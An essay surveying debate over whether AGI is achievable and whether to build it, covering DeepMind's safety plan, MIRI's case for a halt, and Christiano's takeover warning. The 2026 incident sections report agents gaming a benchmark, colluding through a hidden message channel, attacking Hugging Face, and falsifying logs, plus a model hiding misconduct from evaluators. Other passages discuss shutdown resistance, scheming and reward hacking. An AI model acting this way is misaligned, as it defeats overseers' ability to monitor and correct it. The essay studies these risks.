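# Is AGI achievable, and must that be settled before asking how to build it responsibly?

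## What the two questions ask

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can build it. They also disagree about whether they need to answer that question before asking how to build AGI responsibly.

Two papers from 2025 show how different the two questions are. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* how Google DeepMind plans to keep AGI from doing severe harm. They are highly uncertain when such systems will arrive but find 2030 plausible, so they concentrate on safeguards that a developer could quickly add to today's methods. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the field should not organise itself around AGI. They decline to define the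 term because its meaning is in dispute. Other critics doubt that AGI is achievable. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues offer a formal proof in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* that creating a system with human-level cognition is intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow too fast for any real computer.

This disagreement is partly about facts and partly the result of two ambiguous words. "Achievable" can mean at least four things here, and "responsibly" can mean two.

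### What "achievable" can mean

The weakest sense of "achievable" is logical possibility, which requires only that the description of AGI contain no contradiction. Some people doubt even this because they object to the word "general". *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that a system has general intelligence only relative to some distribution of tasks, a way of scoring them and a budget of resources. On this account, the claim that AGI exists or is inevitable is neither true nor false until the tasks are named. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) adds that human intelligence is not truly general either, so a machine that matched it would not be general. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, concedes that no real-world intelligence will ever be completely general, but answers that some systems are still more general than others. That answer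 seems good enough, because the objection defeats claims of unlimited generality but not claims that specify the tasks and the people to compare against.

Physical possibility also requires that the laws of nature permit such a machine. The usual argument is that a brain is a physical system and a suitable computer can simulate any finite physical system, so a computer could in principle do what a brain does. The second premise is a conjecture known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reject this argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, although they are strict materialists. They argue that a simulation needs equations and a starting state, and that nobody can obtain either for the roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles of a brain that constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings.

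Their reply shows that a machine might break no law of physics and still be beyond any procedure that people could carry out. The intractability proof, which *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) disputes, also concerns what people could carry out rather than what physics allows.

A third, narrower and more practical sense is whether current methods can lead to AGI. The technology site TechSpot reported that in a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 AI researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that adding computing power and data to current models would lead to AGI. The question covered only that route, though people often cite the figure as doubt about AGI in general.

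The last sense is that AGI is near, which does not follow directly from the others. Current methods might be enough but still take decades if chips, electricity or money run short. Or they might fail, and somebody might find a better method next year.

Two engineers can agree that the brain is a physical system and that a machine could do what it does, yet disagree about when AGI will arrive. One expects larger versions of today's models to reach it by 2030. The other agrees with Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, that a truly intelligent system should not need the entire internet in order to learn, and expects AGI to require an idea that is still missing. Musser interviewed Bach for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026). Both engineers would say that AGI is achievable, but they may well disagree about whether a government should plan for it this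 decade, because they differ on how soon it will come.

### What "responsibly" can mean

Writers on AGI shift between two senses of building it "responsibly". One is taking care in how it is built, and the other is deciding whether it should be built at all. An engineer building a dam acts responsibly in the first sense by testing the concrete and fitting spillways. Whether to flood the valley is a question of the second kind, and usually someone else decides it.

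Shah and colleagues write about how to train a system that does what its developers intend, how to monitor it in case the training fails, and how to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask questions that no number of technical safeguards can answer, namely what makes a research goal legitimate and who gets to set it.

OpenAI mostly sides with the builders. In its charter, it commits to "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI". It also promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, typically once that project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This promise constrains OpenAI, but it could change who builds AGI without stopping it from being built. OpenAI goes a little further in *Our principles*, where it says it expects periods when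 it must work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds. This is a condition on timing, and read strictly, it could amount to a decision not to build for a while.

The society's survey also touched on this question. Teun van der Weij noted in a post on the forum LessWrong that 77% of respondents put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, while 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. Respondents in the majority could still want AGI, even though they ranked it second.

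Under either sense, people have to act before the facts are known. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society vulnerable.

### Frontier models, scaling and benchmarks

Much of the argument over current methods and how near AGI is is about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. These are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each connection has an adjustable strength called a weight or parameter. Programmers set up a procedure that changes the weights to improve the model's outputs, rather than writing its knowledge in by hand.

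The first and most expensive stage is pre-training, in which developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and the training procedure adjusts its weights whenever it predicts badly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In post-training, developers refine the model using selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The rewards may be based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of the answer. Finally, developers connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, web access or a memory. A model that can plan and use such tools to pursue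 a goal is an AI agent.

Scaling means improving models by using more computation, data and parameters. Its appeal lies in its regularity. Shah and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which a language model's prediction error followed a smooth power law across six orders of magnitude. If *L* is the error and *C* the computation, a power law has the form

*L* ∝ *C*^(−α)

with α a small positive constant, so that every tenfold increase in computation shrinks the error by the same proportion. Developers acted on such curves. By an estimate that Shah and colleagues also cite, the computation in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, which compounds to a factor of more than 200 million. More recently developers have scaled a second quantity, the computation a model spends while answering. Models that write out long chains of intermediate steps before they reply do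 much better at mathematics, programming and science.

However, a power law for prediction error does not describe how intelligence scales. To relate the two, researchers need to measure what models can do, and they mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models. SWE-bench, a typical benchmark, has 2,294 problems from real software projects. A model solves a problem when its repair passes the project's own tests.

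Scores of this kind can be too low or too high, and SWE-bench had problems in both directions. Landgrebe and Smith recount that in February 2026 OpenAI announced it would stop reporting results on a human-checked portion of the benchmark. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model could not solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct repairs. Such flaws lower scores. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the reference solutions, a strong sign that test material had leaked into their training data. This contamination raises scores. Even a benchmark without these problems measures performance only on the tasks it includes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the common finding that systems do well in tests before release and worse in real use.

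### Three definitions of AGI

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology, but the people who later made it popular had not seen the article. Goertzel remembers that in "2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", a title he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates the coinage to 2001. Goertzel liked the echo of the "g factor", the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. According to Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*, the subject was "less taboo (though still far from popular)" after several books in the mid-2000s had made the case for general-purpose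 AI.

The older research sense of AGI comes from this circle. In their book, Goertzel and Pennachin described systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can handle complex problems in many contexts and "learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when their makers built them. Legg's simpler definition is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Neither definition includes a threshold for deciding whether a system qualifies. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, point out that Legg's wording leaves open which tasks and which people.

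OpenAI's charter gives the best-known definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Wages and prices provide a way to measure economic value, but Morris and colleagues point out drawbacks to this definition. Some abilities that are part of intelligence have no clear market value, and law or custom may prevent a system from ever doing a job it is able to do.

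Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed a scale in place of a single threshold. They separate breadth, meaning the range of tasks a system can handle, from performance, meaning how well it does them next to skilled adults. A pocket calculator is superhuman and has almost no breadth. For general systems the levels run as follows:

- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
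- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone, which they also call artificial superintelligence

To count as AGI, a system has to reach the required level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Physical tasks do not count, and consciousness is not required. The required level depends heavily on the comparison group. In their 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. On a specialist's task, that is a much lower standard than the performance of the median specialist.

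Morris and colleagues place Legg's definition at about their Competent level and OpenAI's nearer to Exceptional, so "AGI" can mean performance at the 50th percentile or the 99th. Shah and colleagues wrote their safety plan for Exceptional AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, however, argued in 2023 that that year's language models were already AGI, because they counted breadth and required little performance. Morris and colleagues rated those same models Emerging. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion over whether AGI is here, near or possible to people using different definitions without noting the difference. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) adds that many definitions come from the companies whose products the definitions would be used to judge. Both problems affect OpenAI's suggestion in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or become imminent with its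 Astra model.

### Five positions

Answers to the two questions do not fall on a single scale from optimism to pessimism. People who agree entirely about whether AGI is feasible can still disagree about whether to build it carefully or want nobody to build it yet. Two people may also want the same research money redirected for unrelated reasons, one because they think AGI is impossible and the other because they think it is a poor goal.

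| Position | On feasibility | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Take AGI as a premise and build it responsibly | Current methods may reach it, plausibly by 2030; planning does not require certainty | Have safeguards ready in time |
| AGI is achievable, and nobody should build it yet | Possible, and perhaps near | Hold off until there is good reason to think people can control it |
| AGI is impossible or computationally out of reach | No one can obtain the necessary models, or no real computer could do the work | Correct false expectations and put AI to uses that suit it |
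| AGI is the wrong goal even if it is feasible | Beside the point | Choose specific, worthwhile goals, with more people involved in the choice |
| Prepare institutions without settling the question | Open, and likely to stay open for some time | Build rules, monitoring and expertise that will be useful whether or not AGI arrives |

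## The case for taking AGI as a premise and building it responsibly

The fullest version of this case is the 145-page paper that Shah and colleagues published in April 2025. They call AGI plausible by 2030, without trying to prove that it will arrive, and ask what a developer should have ready in case it does. Nolan (2025), in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, notes that one co-author, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, is more confident and has for decades given 2028 as his median forecast. Her headline presents as a prediction what the paper calls only plausible, but the plan would make sense even to someone who thought AGI unlikely by 2030. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, a summary for the company's website, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) set a low bar for acting, writing that with a technology this powerful, "even a small possibility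 of harm must be taken seriously and prevented".

### The evidence dilemma

Engineers usually make a technology safe by releasing it in stages, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. Shah and colleagues call this "observe and mitigate" and prefer it for most AI risks, because early restrictions can do more harm than good. Their example is airline deregulation, which brought large economic gains without making flying more dangerous.

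The method fails for what they call severe harm, an incident consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. Human extinction counts, while a self-driving car crash does not, since human drivers crash all the time. They leave it to society to draw the line in between. Nobody can let a severe incident happen in order to learn from it. When scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, they had to rule it out by calculation.

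Work on severe harms therefore has to start before the dangerous capabilities exist, and the earlier it starts, the less evidence there is to guide it. Researchers may spend years on safeguards that turn out to be infeasible or unnecessary. Policymakers face the same evidence dilemma. Shah and colleagues handle it by sorting risks according to whether anyone can foresee how the necessary capability would arise. They are working now on the risks that AI could help a hacker attack infrastructure or could deceive the people checking its work. They are putting off work on superintelligence and "goal drift", in which a model's aims change as it reasons and learns after training.

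Putting off work on a risk is safe only if there will be some warning before the risk arrives. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises DeepMind's paper for its candour about what it defers, but he suspects that DeepMind is already wrong to think goal drift is some way off.

### Five assumptions and the safeguards that follow

Designing safeguards for a system requires some assumptions about it. Shah and colleagues state five and explain what each implies for their plan.

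The broadest assumption is that developers will keep building frontier models roughly as they do now, with more computation and data, learning and search, and more efficient algorithms. Samuel Albanie, who contributed mainly to this part of the paper, told Filan in the interview *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* that the assumption would still hold if developers replaced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, but not if they built AI by uploading human brains. Because the assumption allows for new algorithms, it is easier to accept than the claim that most researchers rejected in the 2025 survey, which was about adding computing power and data to current models.

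One piece of evidence is that the computation needed to train a language model to a fixed standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. For the years ahead, Shah and colleagues rely on a study by the research group Epoch, which examined whether a training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4. Epoch concluded that electricity, chips, data and the minimum time for a pass through a large network were each unlikely to prevent this, although the computing campus would draw one to five gigawatts. Scaling this way would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but investors might still pay, since wages make up over half of world output and automation could let them capture some of that.

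This is good evidence that the inputs can keep growing, but weaker evidence that the result will be AGI. Shah and colleagues expect further scaling to bring meaningful gains, though they acknowledge some uncertainty. Those gains could also stop short of the level they plan for, the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

Because of this assumption, they build safeguards around training by feedback. They want the feedback to be accurate and the training to cover the situations where a model is most likely to fail. They also want a monitor that uses little compute to watch the model in use and pass suspicious cases to one that uses more. If current methods stall, much of this work loses its value, but it is also less needed. If a different method takes over, they would have to rethink the plan from the start.

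Shah and colleagues also assume that AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level. They looked for a principled reason why it should and found none. The best chess program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, against a human record of 2882, for an expected score of 98.8% against the strongest player in history. Other systems have passed people at Go and at predicting the shapes of proteins, and newer models handle a much wider range of tasks. However, their best examples come from tasks with a clear right answer or a clear winner. A Go program can play itself millions of times and get a clear result each time, while much professional work offers no comparable way to practice and get feedback.

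If AI capabilities don't stop at the human level, people will eventually have to check work that is better than their own. One proposed solution is "amplified oversight", which uses AI to help with the checking. In one version, two copies of a model each try to point out flaws in the other's answer to a human judge. The judge then only has to decide whether those flaws are real, rather than find subtle mistakes unaided. This may not be enough, because people can be biased even about simple questions. Zvi expects the method to break down at some level of capability and thinks the disagreement is about what that level is.

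The evidence on timing is mostly that forecasters disagree and have a poor record. In 1960 Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate, wrote that machines would be able to do any human job within twenty years. A later review of 95 predictions about AI found no way to tell experts' predictions from non-experts'. This is as much a reason to doubt confident predictions of an early date as of a late one. Shah and colleagues conclude only that they cannot rule out 2030, so they concentrate on safeguards that can be added quickly. Their plan therefore leaves out slower research with stronger guarantees, such as mathematical proofs that a system is safe. They hope others will pursue that research, though Zvi doubts that universities will.

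The fourth assumption is that AI could speed up AI research, producing better AI that speeds it up again. Shah and colleagues take a model of this loop from growth economics. If *A* is the efficiency of AI software and *I* is the research effort,

(1/*A*) · d*A*/d*t* = *θ* · *A*^(−*β*) · *I*^*λ*

Here *θ* is a constant, *β* describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and *λ* describes how much extra effort helps. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *c*. Effort then grows with efficiency, so *I* = *cA*, and

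d*A*/d*t* = *θ* · *c*^*λ* · *A*^(*λ* − *β* + 1)

If *λ* is greater than *β*, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last and progress keeps accelerating; if *λ* is smaller, each doubling takes longer. For computer chess, which has the best data, economists estimate the ratio *λ*/*β* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In several other areas the median estimate is above 1, but the difference is not statistically significant. The model omits the experiments that AI research requires, which makes it too optimistic, but it also holds the number of chips fixed, which makes it too cautious.

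Those estimates could not settle the matter in 2025, and critics including Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta questioned recursive improvement, according to AINews. More direct evidence now comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, which investigated the pace of research inside Anthropic. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that most of the increase probably came from AI doing AI research. That makes the feedback loop hard to dismiss, but a doubling of speed is far from a runaway process. DeepMind, in its later paper on superintelligence, says only that runaway acceleration "cannot be ruled out", according to the website Mentat.

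If AI progress accelerated enough, people would have too little time to notice problems and respond. Shah and colleagues therefore expect AI to do more and more of the safety research, with each trustworthy system helping to train the next. This makes the first system in the chain very important, because a misaligned one could sabotage the research. Zvi recalls that safety researchers once saw this research as the job they would least want to give an AI.

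The last assumption, approximate continuity, supports the rest. Capabilities may rise very fast in calendar time, but Shah and colleagues assume that they will not leap ahead of the computation and research that go into them. One study they cite predicted scores on broad benchmarks only loosely, to within 20 percentage points when computation rose tenfold. Another used models trained with a twentieth of the computation to predict the average error on 17 tasks to within one point. Sudden leaps on single tasks happen, but Shah and colleagues found only a few in which a model went from guessing to over 90% correct in one step of scaling. The two they describe each followed a roughly tenfold increase in computation.

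If capabilities grow this smoothly, developers can test their safeguards on each generation of models and repair them before the next. They can also leave superintelligence for later. Zvi mostly accepts the other assumptions but calls this one "scary as all hell". A model's abilities might grow gradually while its behaviour changes suddenly, because a strategy that used to fail starts to work. He wants developers to decide in advance who can stop a project after a sudden jump, since the pressure not to stop will be strong.

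Something like his worry came up in July 2026. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a model trained for long tasks had failed in new ways during limited internal use, and that its tests before deployment had missed these failures. The company suspended access and wrote new tests based on the failures. Developers can learn this way only if they can survive the first failure.

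Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model that pursues the intended goals. They also restrict what it can reach and monitor what it does, in case it is misaligned anyway. Before relying on a system, they should write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. In the simplest kind, an "inability" case, developers argue that a model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. A harder kind requires them to show that they would catch a harmful action in time. Shah and colleagues think an inability case is appropriate for current models but may soon stop working.

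### Whether the term is too vague to plan around

When DeepMind published its paper on AGI safety, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told TechCrunch that AGI is too ill-defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically". The institute repeated her comment in *DeepMind's 145-page paper on AGI safety may not convince skeptics*. If she is right, a plan for AGI safety has no clearly defined target, and nobody could show that it had worked.

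A Google spokesperson told Nolan that a strict definition was "not central to our argument" and that the safeguards would suit more than one definition. The paper supports a better reply, because its tests look for particular dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and the safeguards take effect when a model shows one. A developer can test for these abilities without deciding whether the model is AGI. Shah and colleagues say that no single level of capability marks where the risks begin, and that they chose the 99th percentile to have something concrete in mind.

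The reply works for the safeguards but not for the forecast that AGI is plausible by 2030, because the forecast depends on what would count as AGI, and the authors' definition leaves room for argument. Filan pointed out that a person who learns ten words of a rare language knows it better than 99% of humanity. Albanie answered that the comparison is only with people who have the skill, which for juggling might mean those who can manage three balls, but he conceded that somebody still has to decide who has the skill. Khlaaf's objection therefore weakens the forecast, which made the headlines, more than it weakens the plan.

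Others said the plan did not go far enough, or questioned its premise. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, told Nolan that the work was admirable but that "much more is needed". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that systems based on language models cannot match the full range of human intelligence.

### The argument that others will build it anyway

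None of this explains why a company that fears severe harm from AGI should build it. The usual answer is that others will build it anyway, so careful developers should be among the leaders. Shah and colleagues come close to this argument when they write that, if a reckless developer races ahead, "restraint from other developers may not accomplish very much". OpenAI's charter relies on similar reasoning, since somebody builds AGI whether OpenAI gets there itself or helps a rival. Anthropic made the point most bluntly when commenting on AI companies' voluntary White House commitments: "you can't do safety from second place". Zvi quotes the remark in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, from a critic's list of complaints. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also has a section on the benefits of its work at the frontier, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

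The companies openly acknowledge the danger. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark praised DeepMind's honesty about misalignment and was puzzled that such statements caused so little alarm. In *Import AI 407*, Clark (2025) imagined a carmaker announcing that its new trucks sometimes break the speed limit when they seem to be unobserved, and that nobody is sure why.

The argument works only if someone else really is going to build AGI. That is easy to believe when several well-funded companies are competing. But it is harder for any one of them to use this as an excuse, because each company that joins in response to the others gives the next company a reason to join.

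A careful leader must also make the outcome safer than it would otherwise have been, and the paper weakens the argument on this point. Shah and colleagues admit that if one developer blocks dangerous uses and its rivals do not, an attacker can switch to a rival's model, so one company's care can be as ineffective as its restraint. They conclude that developers need common standards, and Legg told Axios that the technology "can and should be regulated" (*It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*, 2025). A leading company might help bring such rules about by showing what is practical or by having more influence with legislators, but otherwise its lead protects only its own customers.

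Finally, careful developers must stay careful once they are ahead, and Anthropic's record on this is disputed. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed its deals for $500 billion of computing, its heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a new version of its safety policy that drops earlier promises to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, answered with decisions that had hurt the company: delaying a powerful model, refusing to sell to companies based in China and clashing with the US defence department. Zvi agrees that these decisions hurt the company. But he explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks everyone should have to do, and leaves unclear how far it would follow the stricter rules if others did not.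 The whole argument assumes competition with less careful rivals, so a promise that may lapse when rivals do not share it gives little protection.

### Responsible building in 2026

Events in 2026 tested several of these safeguards. In July, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. Some agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let outside researchers examine the records, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened.

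OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal store and began exchanging messages by creating folders in its cache. Within a few days, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and they looked for a way to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags, but they did not submit them. They had inferred from the benchmark's published description that the scoring program would also check how each agent had obtained its flag, though OpenAI had never switched on such a check. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The first reports described this as an attempt to steal the answers, but METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked.

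Many of these agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. This fits Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment, in which a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Shah and colleagues had also warned that monitoring must work even when AI systems collude. Some agents learned to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

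METR's account has limits. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and let the company remove non-public information, though they say they mentioned every important removal. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the investigation wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have. Other companies had similar problems. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic had reported agents escaping from their test environments to cheat, and METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major developers.

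In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the break-in and early signs that its Astra model might have reached the company's highest level of danger in cyberattacks. The company admitted that it had not monitored all the training and test runs in which models used tools. It now monitors all such runs for its more capable models, which takes roughly 20% as much computation as the runs themselves. Staff who receive an alert have 30 minutes to show that it is false, and should otherwise stop the run. Some of this monitoring depends on reading a model's written reasoning, which does not always reflect what drives its behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026)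 reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company trains its models in ways meant to keep them from learning to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

The August measures also put stronger barriers between risky runs and the internet. When OpenAI announced them, many runs involving Astra were still on hold until staff could move them into environments that met the new security standard. Safety and alignment research had priority. The company also planned to combine its training and deployment safeguards in the policy that defines its danger levels.

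The pause is evidence that competition does not make all restraint impossible. A leading company stopped work at what it called "great cost", with no law requiring it to. But the pause was short and came after a failure, whereas the plan that Shah and colleagues describe was meant to have the safeguards in place first. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, later resigned and said that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", in a statement reproduced in Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

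Anthropic has tried to show in writing that its models are safe enough. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, its August 2026 risk report runs to 186 pages and covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. In the report, the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It did so partly because its Mythos 5 model shut down a competing agent and hid its own misconduct from evaluators in controlled tests, according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia. An outside reviewer, METR (2026), had already examined the section on automated research in the February edition and expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

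METR later questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low, according to Zvi. That agreement is less reassuring if the risk is low only because the models lack the ability to do catastrophic harm. Shah and colleagues call a safety argument on those grounds an inability case, and it will get weaker as the models become more capable.

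## The case that AGI is achievable and should not be built yet

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have spent two decades studying how to make advanced AI pursue the aims people give it. They doubt that developers will have anything to replace the inability case once it stops working. Yet MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* starts from a forecast close to DeepMind's. MIRI would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. *The Problem* concludes that nobody should build it yet.

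If AGI is likely to arrive soon, there is less time to decide what to do about it, but the forecast doesn't settle what to do. Even some people building AI now say this. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence was arriving. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he also urged the industry to stop assuming that somebody will build superintelligence and asking only how to build it safely.

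### From human-level AI to a worldwide halt

MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, and it expects AGI to lead there quickly. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, developers can add computing power by connecting more chips, and an AI that could do AI research could help improve itself. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Shah and colleagues also assume that AI will not stop at human level, so the two camps agree up to this point.

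MIRI calls a system goal-oriented if it keeps acting on the world in ways that produce a particular long-term outcome, whether or not it has desires or feelings. The standard example is Stockfish, the leading chess program. If an opponent blocks one line of attack, Stockfish switches to another, but it always plays to win. Companies are trying to build systems that can carry out long projects in an unpredictable world, which also requires changing methods while pursuing the same goal. Such a system will tend to treat anything that could stop it as an obstacle. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, keeps the same goal and controls more resources, so it could resist a shutdown without any instinct for self-preservation.

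This would be much less alarming if developers could choose the AI's goal. MIRI divides that task into outer alignment, which is picking the right goal, and inner alignment, which is getting any chosen goal into the system. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem because training adjusts a model's behavior without giving developers a direct way to set or check its goal. Natural selection "trained" humans only to leave descendants, but it gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Similarly, a model may learn a substitute for the intended goal that produces the right behavior in training but different behavior later.

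MIRI also argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goal would kill everyone. Even if it did not hate people, it might use up the land, energy and materials they live on, or kill them because they could build a rival. MIRI pictures a superintelligence as at least as capable as a nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, which would fit almost two centuries of thought into a week. MIRI grants that experiments would not speed up as much. It rejects the hope that a superintelligence would keep people around to trade with, since humans did not go on trading with horses once they had cars.

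MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at upward of 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. A number that high requires near-certainty all the way through. Let *p*₁ to *p*₄ be the probabilities that AI passes human level, that it then has long-term goals, that the goals are wrong and that the result is lethal, each given the ones before. The risk by this route is

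*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄

If each of the four probabilities is 0.9, their product is about 0.66. They must average more than 0.97 for the product to exceed 0.9. But the case for a halt does not depend on a probability that high, since many people would want to stop at 66%, or at 10%. A critic therefore has to do more than show that MIRI is overconfident.

### Whether capable systems must have dangerous goals

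MIRI posted its essay *The Problem* on LessWrong in August 2025, and many of the replies challenged the steps in its argument about goals. One commenter, who studies the inner workings of language models, noted that people can shut such a model down with a button and usually run agents inside a closed software environment. This was a reasonable description of 2025, but it is less comforting since July 2026, when agents that OpenAI thought it had isolated attacked Hugging Face.

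Other critics disputed the essay's claim that AI vastly outstrips any human at a task almost as soon as it can do the task at all. A commenter replied that this does not fit chess, mathematics, essay writing or programming, and a defender of the essay conceded that the passage was "decidedly hyperbolic". Several years of roughly human-level AI would give researchers time to study it and use it for safety work. The same critic thought that three years of such AI would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

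A defender of this case answered by comparing AGI to a dragon raised by a city. The city can learn a lot while the dragon is small. But some day the dragon will be strong enough to burn the city down, and then whatever its keepers have learned must work the first time, however slowly the dragon grew. Suppose two dozen things change between the safe period and the dangerous one. If the keepers notice early signs of half of them and anticipate half of the rest, six will still take them by surprise.

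The critic accepted that developers cannot test for a takeover by letting one happen, but denied that this makes their safeguards likely to fail. A machine built in America usually works in Australia. To show that safeguards are different, someone has to name a change between testing and real use that would defeat them. The critic himself named the most likely one, which is that a system might behave well only because it cannot yet win. Developers would then learn very little from a good test result, because a trustworthy system and a scheming one would both pass. If systems do not scheme, developers can learn a good deal from testing weaker models. MIRI's argument is therefore strongest if training tends to produce systems that hide their aims, which the dragon story does not show.

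Another commenter expected advanced AI to be safe because many systems would compete, and markets and institutions already get useful behaviour out of selfish people. Others replied that millions of agents might be copies of a few models with the same aims, and that competition protects people only while they have something the AI systems need. They argued that agents far more capable than any firm could legally take everything people own through contracts, advertising and lobbying.

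### Paul Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano gives a more concrete reason to expect hidden aims. He helped invent the method of training models on human preferences, led safety work at the US government's main AI agency and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. On 9 November, in the first of three Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) reproduces the lecture. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that a president would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military.

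Christiano's explanation begins with how developers grade models. Training strengthens whatever behaviour gets a high score, which can include exploiting loopholes instead of doing anything helpful. If developers penalise the cheating they catch, they may get a model that cheats less or one that hides it better. Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* (2026) reports his fear that such a system would come to treat the people enforcing the rules as obstacles. MIRI holds that nobody can predict which goal a model will learn in place of the intended one. Christiano suggests that it could be a high score, and he has evidence that models already pursue one, since the July agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how OpenAI was scoring them.

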